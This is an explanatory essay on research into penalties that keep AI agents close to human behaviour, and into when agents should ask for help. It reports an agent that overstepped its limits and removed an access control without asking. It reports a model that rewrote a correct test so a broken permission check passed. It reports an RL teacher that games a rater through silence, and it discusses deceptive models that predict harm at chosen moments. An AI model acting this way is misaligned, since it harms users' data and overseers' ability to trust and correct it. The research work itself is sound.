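Go has two players with opposed interests, so a strong move is strong whatever the opponent is used to. In other games, a move is good only if the other players respond to it in a certain way. For example, if everyone in a hospital keeps left, a robot that has practised only with copies of itself may have learned to keep right, which works with the copies but not with the hospital's staff.

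Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players form and break alliances, is like this even when the players can't talk. In 2021 Anton Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta trained an agent for it entirely by self-play, and found that its strategy was incompatible with that of agents trained on human games. The following year they trained new agents, called Diplodocus, to win, with a KL penalty for departing from a model of human play. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, one Diplodocus agent ranked first and another third.

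Here the penalty made the agents better at the actual task, because they had to respond to human habits. The agents still departed from human play when the gain was large enough, and they could hardly have beaten nearly everyone by only copying people.

### What closeness does to language models

Experiments often give a language model several tries at each problem. Pass@16, for example, is the share of problems for which at least one of 16 answers is right. A model that gives the same answer 16 times gains nothing from the extra tries, so a large gap between pass@1 and pass@16 is a rough sign of useful variety.

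Training on reward alone tends to reduce that variety. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that in a simplified setting with a fixed list of answers, two standard algorithms without a KL penalty eventually put all their probability on one answer, even when several are correct. Huang and colleagues describe one reason. If a model gives two correct answers equally often, a random training step might move it to 60/40 or 40/60 with equal chance. The average of the two outcomes is still 50/50, but the model is less varied in either case, and this loss of variety accumulates over many steps.

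A penalty can therefore protect variety. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that it preserves some of the original model's diversity but somewhat reduces accuracy on the training problems. This helps the model generalise if the original was capable, but the penalty can hold back learning if the original was weak. The protection is often incomplete. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) cites several studies in which training on human preferences substantially reduced the diversity of a model's output despite a KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward itself pushes a model towards less varied output, and that the penalty only opposes this push.

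Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared penalties directly in *The Choice of Divergence*. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model to write database queries, then tested it on new queries and on mathematics, which the training had not covered. All figures are percentages. For the mathematics scores, the model was allowed between 8 and 64 tries per problem.

| Training | Queries, one try | Queries, 16 tries | Mathematics, several tries |
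|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.4 | 75.0 | 60.35 |
| Reward only (GRPO, a standard algorithm) | 58.5 | 67.7 | 52.37 |
| Reward and reverse KL penalty | 60.0 | 71.8 | 48.45 |
| Reward and forward KL penalty | 60.4 | 71.6 | 60.98 |

Every kind of training improved the model's first-try accuracy but reduced the number of queries it could solve within 16 tries. The two penalties had almost the same effect on queries, but only the forward one preserved the model's mathematical ability. Li and colleagues attribute the loss to the reverse direction, and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) also attributes collapse to it. But the comparison doesn't isolate direction, because the forward method applied its penalty only to problems that the original model had solved in at least six of eight tries. It used examples of the model's correct answers to those problems and left the model free to explore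 on the rest. Some of the benefit may come from that choice. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that reverse KL can preserve old knowledge better, because a model can shift one kind of answer towards the reward without disturbing the others.

The trade-off was clearer when Li and colleagues applied a closely related penalty to all the training problems. The model then solved 76.6% of queries within 16 tries, slightly more than the original model and the most of any version, but it solved 57.4% on the first try, less than with no penalty.

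Training a model to stay close to a single correct example is more restrictive. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) studies a method in which a copy of the model, the teacher, sees one correct answer and then grades the student's answers word by word. A correct answer that takes a different approach shares less with the example, so the teacher grades it lower. On science questions, one model trained this way averaged 69.1% on the first try and 75.5% within 16 tries. With GRPO, which rewards every correct answer equally, it averaged 62.0% and 84.0%. A second model's first-try averages were nearly equal, at 72.7% and 71.9%, but GRPO again did better within 16 tries, by 83.6% to 78.7%.

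Nicolicioiu and colleagues also built a task that measures discovery. A model had to find a path through a graph in which several routes reached the target, some shorter and easier than others. For the test, they removed links from some routes, so only a model that had explored different routes in training could do well. Models that had learned from sampled examples failed almost completely. More varied examples didn't help, even when they came from a model trained specifically for variety. This is a little like the children who explored a toy less after a complete lesson, although nothing suggests that the cause is the same.

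Huang and colleagues propose a more precise penalty, which compares the learner with the reference only on correct answers. Suppose the reference gives two correct answers 30% and 20% of the time and is wrong the other 50%, while the learner gives them 54% and 36% of the time and is wrong 10%. The ordinary penalty is 0.37, even though the learner has improved. Huang's penalty is zero, because the correct answers are still in the ratio of three to two. It would still penalise a correct answer that the reference hardly ever gave, so it protects the existing variety of correct answers but doesn't encourage the learner to discover new ones.

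These results suggest that, compared with training on reward alone, a closeness penalty usually helps a model keep the range of good answers it already has. It also discourages answers outside that range. The experiments provide less evidence of how many discoveries this prevents, because a test can seldom count solutions that nobody has found.

### A proof need not look like a human proof

In mathematics, a program can check an answer without comparing it with anything people have written. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximation methods is computationally intractable. The release included a version for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse*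 (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years on the conjecture, found the proof's central construction entirely new.

The proof's novelty was no obstacle to accepting it, because Lean applies the same rules to unfamiliar steps as to familiar ones. People still have to check that the formal statement expresses the conjecture they care about, but they can do that without understanding the proof.

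A strong closeness penalty could have prevented such a proof. Suppose a model of human mathematicians gives a correct but unfamiliar argument a probability of one in a billion, and the reward is 1 for a correct proof and 0 otherwise. The best policy produces the argument about once in 45,000 attempts when λ is 0.1, and almost every time when λ is 0.01. Removing the penalty doesn't guarantee that the model will find the argument, because training can reinforce an argument only after the model has produced it.

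### Staying close and still doing what nobody would

The case for a closeness penalty is strongest when the reward is flawed. If the robot's reward omits injuries, the penalty for acting unlike the nurse may be all that keeps the robot from lifting the tray over the patient. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this protection can fail even when the nurse is entirely trustworthy.

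The penalty measures the robot's KL divergence from a model of the nurse. KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so a robot that is close to a good model can still be far from the nurse. Suppose the nurse never pushes the bed, the model gives pushing a probability of 1%, and the robot pushes on 1% of runs. The robot's penalty is zero because it matches the model exactly, and the model is close to the nurse, since KL(nurse‖model) is only 0.01. But KL(robot‖nurse) is infinite, because the robot sometimes does something the nurse never would.

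A careful model has to give some probability to actions the demonstrator hasn't taken. After ten runs without waiting or pushing, an observer can't rule out either one, and a model that gave both a probability of zero would make waiting impossible for the robot. But the same caution that keeps waiting possible also keeps pushing possible, and a robot that earns more reward by pushing will exploit that.

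Cohen and colleagues prove this for an idealised imitator that gives some weight to every computable account of the demonstrator, and more to simpler ones. Suppose the fire alarm goes off for the first time. For every account of how the nurse behaves, there is another that matches it up to the first alarm and afterwards does whatever maximises the robot's reward. No past data can distinguish the two, and the second takes only a little longer to write down, so the imitator must give it a non-negligible weight. If accounts of the second kind get a millionth of the total weight, the robot can switch permanently to maximising its reward, and its total KL divergence from the imitator will be at most ln(1,000,000), or about 14.

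This bound does not depend on how long the new behaviour lasts or how much data the imitator has. More data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

The researchers tested part of the argument with Mixtral, a language model trained to predict text. One copy played a student in a conversation, and a second copy was trained by reinforcement learning to play the teacher. The teacher earned more reward when an automatic rater scored the student's replies as more positive. The researchers limited the teacher's KL divergence from the original model to a total of 10 or 20 over the whole conversation.

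The teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from a student counted as neutral and reliably earned half the maximum reward, and empty turns left room for more replies. The first silences added a lot of divergence from the original model because it gave them a low probability. Once the transcript contained several, the original model predicted more of the same, so continuing added almost no divergence. With a divergence limit of 20, the teacher could even change its line spacing to fit in more turns.

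With a limit of 10, the trained model can reliably do what the original model would do in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep responding with silence to a student who says "I didn't want to bother you." So the trained model was probably further from real teachers than from the original model, which imitates them. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 chose the original model over the trained one 84.7% of the time with a limit of 10, and 88.7% with a limit of 20.

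A silent teacher is a mild failure, and the theorem concerns an imitator that nobody could build. The experiment also leaves out a step of the argument, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward. But the experiment does show that a small average divergence per word provides little reassurance. In longer conversations, the limit per word was lower, yet the teacher was silent for at least as large a share of the time.

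### The price of closing the gap

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and assigns each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. If the true model is in the set, the imitator never overestimates how likely the demonstrator is to take an action, so an AI that stays close to the imitator stays at least as close to the demonstrator.

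Suppose three models of the nurse remain plausible:

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass left | 50% | 45% | 40% | 40% |
| Pass right | 30% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Take the other corridor | 20% | 20% | 15% | 15% |
| Wait | 0% | 9% | 18% | 0% |
| Push the bed | 0% | 1% | 2% | 0% |

The robot can no longer push the bed, but it can't wait either. The lowest probabilities add up to only 80%, so the imitator asks for help with the remaining 20% probability. Cohen and colleagues accept that any penalty strong enough to rule out radically inhuman behaviour could also limit what a superhuman system achieves. Nobody yet knows how to run this imitator at a practical scale.

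Other measures of closeness might catch the silent teacher while suppressing fewer good new behaviours. A commenter on a LessWrong summary of the paper suggests also comparing high-level summaries of behaviour, since a summary of the silent conversation would look odd even though most of its individual words added little to the measured difference from human behaviour. The same discussion contains a case for judging results instead of methods, since someone can reasonably reward an AI for curing malaria or winning at chess even if no person would take the steps along the way. That works when the result includes everything that matters, as it does in chess. But a delivered tray is a normal result even if the robot lifted it over the patient.

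### When the penalty is worth paying

A closeness penalty is most useful when resembling people is part of the task, as in the game Diplomacy or in writing an email in someone's style. It also makes sense when the reward is unreliable and the reference already does the job well, because the learner has little to gain from departing and possibly a lot to lose. Even so, the designer should measure the total divergence over a whole task, and a model of a person is less reliable in situations the person never faced.

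The penalty for departing from human behaviour is hard to justify once there is a better way to judge the action. With a proof checker, it doesn't matter whether a proof resembles human ones. Similarly, if a supervisor confirms that waiting in the corridor is fine, the designer can stop penalizing the robot for waiting while still penalizing it for pushing the bed.

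## What should an agent do when it cannot tell whether a departure is acceptable?

Suppose trolleys block the gaps on both sides of the bed. The robot can take the other corridor, as the nurse sometimes did. It can wait, which would save two minutes but which it has never seen the nurse do. Or it can call a supervisor and ask whether waiting is acceptable.

### When a question is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that waiting is unacceptable, L the harm if it is, b the gain over the fallback if it isn't, and q the cost of asking. Suppose for now that the supervisor always answers correctly. If falling back scores zero, the other two options score, on average,

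wait without asking: (1 − p)b − pL

ask, and wait only if the answer is yes: (1 − p)b − q

Asking therefore beats waiting unasked when pL is greater than q, and beats falling back when (1 − p)b is greater than q.

With L = 50, b = 2 and q = 1, the robot should wait without asking if p is below 2%, ask if p is between 2% and 50%, and fall back if p is higher. If q were above about 1.92, asking would never be the best option, and the robot should wait only if p were below about 4%.

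Whether the robot ever learns that waiting is fine depends on how often it assumes the nurse would wait if it were. After the same ten runs without waiting, one observer was 82% sure that waiting is unacceptable and another only 22%, because they made different assumptions about this. At 82%, the expected benefit of asking is 0.36, which is less than the penalty for asking, so the robot takes its fallback action instead. Each further run without waiting makes it surer, so it never asks. At 22%, the expected benefit is 1.56, so the robot asks and learns that waiting is fine.

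This calculation counts only the present delivery. If the robot expects to meet the same problem three times and the answer will hold each time, a yes is worth 6, and even the robot at 82% should ask. But it should ask soon, because after 30 runs without waiting, the same assumptions put p at 99.9%, and a question would be worthwhile only if the robot could use the answer about 700 times.

### An imitator that acts only where its models agree

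The cautious imitator of the last section comes from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. It has no separate training period and nobody ever resets its surroundings, so it has to be careful from the start. Each time it must act, it goes through four steps:

1. It updates the weights of its models of the demonstrator by Bayes' rule, using only actions that the demonstrator chose.
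2. It ranks the models and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those above it.
3. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives.
4. It picks actions with those probabilities. With the probability left over, it hands control to the demonstrator and learns from what he or she does.

For example, if four models have weights of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%, and α is 5%, the imitator keeps the first three and drops the fourth because it has only 1% of the total.

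The imitator's safety depends on keeping the true model. In the last section's example, only the first of the three models assigned zero probability to both waiting and pushing the bed, and that was enough to stop the imitator from doing either. Suppose the imitator asks for help and the nurse waits. That rules out the first model, so the imitator will now wait 9% of the time. It will also push the bed 1% of the time, because both remaining models assign at least that probability to pushing it. If the nurse would never push the bed, the true model was not among the three.

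Cohen and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the true model is on the list from the beginning, with some initial weight w. The chance that it always remains among the kept models is then at least 1 − α/w. With w at 10% and α at 0.1%, that is 99%. They also proved that the imitator asks less and less often. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step and |A| is the number of actions, then on average

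Σ θ³ ≤ |A| · (24/w + 12) / α³

For five actions and the same w and α, the limit is about 1.3 trillion, so a robot could ask on a tenth of all steps for about a quadrillion steps without reaching it. A further theorem shows that events very unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the imitator. But with these numbers, its bound is uninformative unless the demonstrator's chance of causing the event is below one in 10^3,000.

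The imitator did much better than this in a small simulation, where it stood in for a travel agent choosing restaurants for three fussy clients. It started with about half a million models of the agent's choices, including the true one. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked about 487 questions per run, and no client quit. Only about three steps in eight involved a client, so it asked on roughly 4% of the steps that required a decision.

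### How many questions would it need?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised a difficulty in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the forum post that announced the work. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely models of a person, only one of them right, and 1,000 dangerous decisions to make. On 999 of these, all the models predict the correct action except a single wrong one, which is different each time. On the remaining decision, which the imitator can't identify in advance, all the wrong models predict the same disastrous action. An imitator that follows the majority will cause the disaster, while one that asks the person whenever any model disagrees will ask about every decision.

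So the number of questions can grow in proportion to 1/w, while errors in ordinary Bayesian prediction grow only with the logarithm of 1/w. For 1,000 models, that could mean 1,000 questions rather than about ten. Christiano worried about models that predict a person accurately until a well-chosen moment and then predict something harmful, perhaps because they are capable systems with their own aims. If each extra bit of description halves a model's initial weight, and the true model takes 100 more bits to describe than a harmful one, the number of questions could approach 2^100, or about 10^30.

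Michael Cohen conceded the worst case but thought it unrealistic. He argued that most wrong models of a person go wrong early, so the first questions should each remove a large share of them. Models that err only later would often do so at the same important moments, so one question could expose many at once. Christiano answered that if safety rests on this argument, somebody needs to prove it. A competent harmful model would also avoid moments when disagreement was likely to trigger a question.

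Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher, sketched a rule that asks less. Suppose there are two possible actions, harmful models have a total initial weight of at most ε, and the true model has at least δ. The imitator acts if the weight behind one action exceeds the weight behind the other by more than ε, or if no surviving model supports the other. Otherwise it asks. When the margin is larger than ε, the harmful models can't have tipped the balance. The number of questions is roughly

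log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ

With ε at 1% and δ at 0.1%, that comes to about 17. Christiano accepted this for a person who always does the same thing in the same situation, but he thought there was a significant probability that ε/δ is 2^100 or more, in which case the rule doesn't help.

Cohen's optimism seems justified in the example of the nurse and the tray, because there is no reason to expect a crude, wrong model of the nurse to make its mistakes only at the worst moment. The objection is more serious for a powerful imitator whose set of models is broad enough to include some that can plan.

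### What lets a lesson carry over

A robot never sees exactly the same corridor twice, so it has to judge when an earlier answer still applies. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies this problem for errors that cannot be repaired. The score for each round is the chance of avoiding such an error, and the agent tries to maximise the product of its scores. This is demanding because an agent that is 99.9% safe in each of 1,000 rounds has only a 37% chance of getting through them all.

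They first proved that an agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of rounds can be almost certain to fail, even if its mentor never fails. Suppose there are a million situations grouped into 10,000 kinds. For each kind, one of two actions is safe and the other carries an average one-in-40,000 risk of catastrophe each time it is taken, but knowing the safe action for one kind doesn't help identify it for the others. An agent that asks 100 questions has to guess for at least 9,900 kinds, and will guess wrong about half the time. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about four in a million.

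To escape this, the agent needs a mentor whose behaviour follows a learnable pattern, meaning that it belongs to a known class of policies that isn't too varied. It also needs what Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. If m(s) is the mentor's action in situation s, and μ(s,a) is the chance that action a avoids catastrophe there, then for some constant c and any other situation s′

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ c · distance(s, s′)

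Borrowing the mentor's action from a similar situation is nearly as safe as using the right one. A later paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a measure of distance based on size alone would be wrong, and a better one would put the two spots far apart.

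Under the algorithm, the agent mostly follows an ordinary learning method that predicts the mentor's action. Before acting, it finds the nearest earlier situation in which the mentor chose the predicted action. If that situation is too far from the current one, it asks the mentor. It also asks at random times to keep learning. The learning method limits how often the agent differs from the mentor, and the distance check limits the damage when it does. As the planned number of rounds grows, both the agent's total extra risk relative to the mentor and the share of rounds in which it asks approach zero.

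A robot that has never seen the nurse wait has no earlier case to compare with, so it must ask before waiting. If it has seen the nurse wait behind a trolley in a similar corridor, it may not need to ask.

The 2025 paper extends the result to tasks in which the agent's actions determine where it ends up, with no second attempts. An agent alone in such a world may face two doors, one leading to permanent success and the other to permanent failure, with no way to tell them apart. With a mentor's help, both the agent's total shortfall in reward and its number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps T, in proportion to

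T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

if we ignore constants and logarithms. Here n is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. For a million steps, this is 100,000 questions if n is 2, and about 530,000 if n is 10. With n at 10, it would take 10^22 steps to bring the rate down to one question in ten. Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It also needs exact distances between situations, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar ones, and nobody has built one. They suggest that starting with a set of recorded demonstrations could greatly reduce the questions.

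### Treating anything new as a possible disaster

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proposes an agent that pursues reward rather than imitating anyone. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the designer makes the agent believe they could be as low as −M. After a long period of high rewards, the agent believes it has little to gain and much to lose from trying something new. Whenever its forecast of future reward falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over.

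If a new situation has a probability P of leading to −M forever, the forecast is at most 1 − (M + 1)P. With M at 999, a 0.2% chance of disaster is enough for the agent to bring in the mentor. A larger M makes the agent more timid, much as a larger L does in the rule for asking.

Ebtekar and Cohen proved that, if M is large enough, the agent never brings about a simple kind of event on its own until a mentor has done so. "Simple" means that a short computer program could recognise the event, and each extra bit in that program doubles the M required. This stops the agent from being the first to push the bed, but also from being the first to wait, because the method cannot tell good novelty from bad, as Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge. Once a mentor has waited, the agent can decide for itself whether to wait. A more adventurous mentor would therefore make the agent more capable, as long as the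 mentor was still safe.

They also proved that the agent does about as well as its best mentor at nearly all times, while relying on mentors less and less. The decline can be slow. On the schedule in their proof, an agent that discounts later rewards by 1% per step would still be under a mentor's control about 70% of the time after a million steps. No computer could run this idealised agent exactly, and there are no experiments yet.

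### Asking what the nurse would do, or whether waiting is all right

In all these methods, asking for help means that the mentor acts or shows what they would do. This is a poor way to learn whether waiting is acceptable. If the nurse would wait on 1% of occasions, the robot must ask about 100 times, on average, to see the nurse wait once. A supervisor could confirm that waiting is acceptable by answering yes to a single question. The earlier results on learning from yes-or-no answers showed a similar advantage.

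A mentor needs to know only one safe action, while a judge has to recognise every dangerous one. Ebtekar and Cohen draw this comparison with a 2018 system by Saunders and colleagues, in which a person blocked catastrophic actions until a model trained on those interventions could take over. A nurse who had never thought about fire doors could still demonstrate a safe delivery but, as a judge, might let the robot wait in front of one.

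Other kinds of information could also help to separate the unusual from the unacceptable:

| Information | What the robot could learn about waiting | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no to a proposal | Whether it is acceptable at this bed | The supervisor may approve a mistake |
| Examples of bad behaviour | Nothing, unless someone has waited where it was wrong | Bad runs include harmless actions |
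| Several demonstrators | That it is acceptable, once a reliable one waits | They may all share the same habits |
| Ratings of alternatives | How it compares with the detour | Someone has to put it on the list |
| A stated reason | Where it is acceptable and where it isn't | The robot may apply the reason too widely |

Stated reasons seem the most efficient. "Don't stop there, you're blocking the fire door" covers every fire door in the hospital, and suggests that stopping elsewhere is fine. But the robot has to work out how far the reason extends, and *The Memory Trap* (2026) shows that language agents that write notes for their own later use can get this badly wrong. In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 had written a note after harmlessly deleting a scratch file. With that note, it removed an access-control step from another system without asking, which let every reader on the account open confidential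 case files. Its behaviour was unsafe in all ten trials.

In another experiment, the same model had repaired ten out-of-date software tests and noted that it should fix the test and leave the code alone. It then came to a correct test that had exposed a broken permission check. It noticed the bug, but rewrote the test to allow an unknown user to delete things. These selected examples don't show how common the problem is, but they show what can happen when an agent has a lesson without a good measure of which situations are similar. A supervisor who approves waiting should say whether the approval covers this bed, this corridor or the whole hospital.

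### Learning from runs that went wrong

Bad examples are sometimes easier to get than good ones, because hospitals and car companies keep records of accidents. *UNIQ* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2024) trained simulated robots to behave as differently as possible from a set of runs labelled undesirable. Runs were undesirable if their total safety cost was above a limit. The learner also had a larger set of unlabelled runs, of which 400 were safe and 1,600 unsafe in the setting below. Each pair of numbers gives the reward, then the safety cost.

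| Task | Copying the whole collection | SafeDICE, an earlier method | UNIQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reach a goal | 27.1 / 48.8 | 27.0 / 46.8 | 23.4 / 27.1 |
| Car robot, reach a goal | 34.1 / 52.0 | 33.5 / 50.5 | 27.9 / 31.0 |
| Point robot, press a button | 29.2 / 118.7 | 28.8 / 114.6 | 10.3 / 19.1 |
| Car robot, press a button | 21.0 / 191.4 | 21.4 / 198.1 | 5.1 / 65.8 |

UNIQ had the lowest cost on every task. In the goal tasks, the loss of reward was fairly small. The car robot gave up 18% of the reward from copying and avoided 40% of the cost. In the button tasks, it gave up between 65% and 76% of the reward. Hoang and colleagues explain that avoiding the undesirable actions left the robot no high-reward options. They also note that an undesirable run may contain good actions. If a robot drives carefully down the corridor for a minute and then pushes the bed, a learner that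 must differ from the whole run may avoid careful driving too.

Good examples can correct for this. Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, combine the two by minimising

KL(learner‖good) − k · KL(learner‖bad)

where k sets how strongly the bad examples repel the learner. They proved that the problem keeps a convenient bowl shape (it is convex) as long as k is at most 1, so the good examples must count for at least as much as the bad ones.

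For a single choice with k at one half, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to the square of its share of the good examples, divided by its share of the bad ones. Suppose the good examples pass left 60% of the time, pass right 38% and push the bed 2%, through occasional carelessness. The bad ones pass left 60% of the time, pass right 20% and push 20%. The robot will then push only 0.15% of the time, down from 2% in the good examples. But it will also pass left 45% of the time instead of 60%, just because passing left is common in the bad examples. Waiting appears in neither set, so the comparison gives the robot no reason to try it.

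Bateman and colleagues use a robot's own failures as the bad examples. When their robot averages several demonstrated paths and hits an obstacle, a person picks out the failed run, and the algorithm multiplies the robot's policy by a factor close to zero near the failed path and roughly constant elsewhere. Each failure therefore nearly rules out paths close to it. For example, if a policy goes left 40% of the time, straight on 20% and right 40%, a factor of 0.05 on going straight reduces its probability to about 1% and leaves left and right equally likely.

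The algorithm also accounts for the harmless parts of a failed run. It divides the space into blocks and exempts any block that more than half of the successful demonstrations pass through, such as the area around the starting point. Without an exemption like this, the success rate dropped sharply, because each failure also drove the robot away from places it needed to go.

With a real robot arm and three ways around a box, success rose from 10% to 100% after five rounds of feedback. In a simpler simulated task with two demonstrations, it rose from 0% to 60%. On a harder course with two rows of obstacles, it reached 50% after three rounds. Each rate comes from only ten runs. On the harder course, two of the successful runs went through a central gap that none of the relevant demonstrations had used. The robot found this acceptable new path because the feedback ruled out particular failures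 and left other unfamiliar paths open. Learning from failures is reasonable when a failure means bumping into a box, but a robot using the same method would have to try lifting a tray over a patient before it learned not to.

### When the supervisor is busy, mistaken or too late

The rule for asking assumed that the supervisor's answers are always correct. Suppose instead that he or she approves every acceptable proposal, but also a share m of unacceptable ones. Asking is then worth

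(1 − p)b − pmL − q

If the supervisor mistakenly approves 5% of unacceptable actions, the advantage of asking over falling back drops from 0.56 to 0.01 for the robot at 22%. If the rate is 10%, that robot does better to take the other corridor without asking. For the robot at 82%, a yes from a supervisor with the 5% rate lowers p only to 19%. Waiting makes sense only below about 4%, so this robot would also need a yes from a second person who judges independently.

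Experiments often leave this problem out. *How²* (2025) studies agents that learn when to ask how-to questions, but it uses simulated teachers and assumes they are accurate. Its agents also store answers without correcting them later, so a wrong answer could keep causing harm long after the conversation.

A nurse who has answered thirty questions on a shift will probably read the next one less carefully, so frequent questions can raise both q and m. One remedy is to group the questions. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda describe a 2021 method by Hoque and colleagues in which the learner starts asking when its predicted error exceeds one threshold and continues until it falls below a lower one. The person answers more questions in total but has fewer interruptions.

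The agent also has to ask early enough to get an answer before it acts. A robot travelling at one metre per second, with a supervisor who takes 20 seconds to reply, must ask at least 20 metres before it reaches the bed. If it stops beside the bed to ask whether it may wait there, it is already doing what it is asking permission to do. Handing over control has the same problem, because the mentor has to start from whatever position the agent has got into. Ebtekar and Cohen list this among the open questions for their method, since a mentor who would never have caused a disaster may be unable to prevent one that is already under way.

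Even stopping to ask may be unsafe if every machine does it at once, a possibility Christiano raised in the forum discussion. For example, the first time a hospital's fire alarm goes off, every robot might stop and call for help because the situation is unfamiliar. Staff would then have to evacuate patients around the stationary robots.
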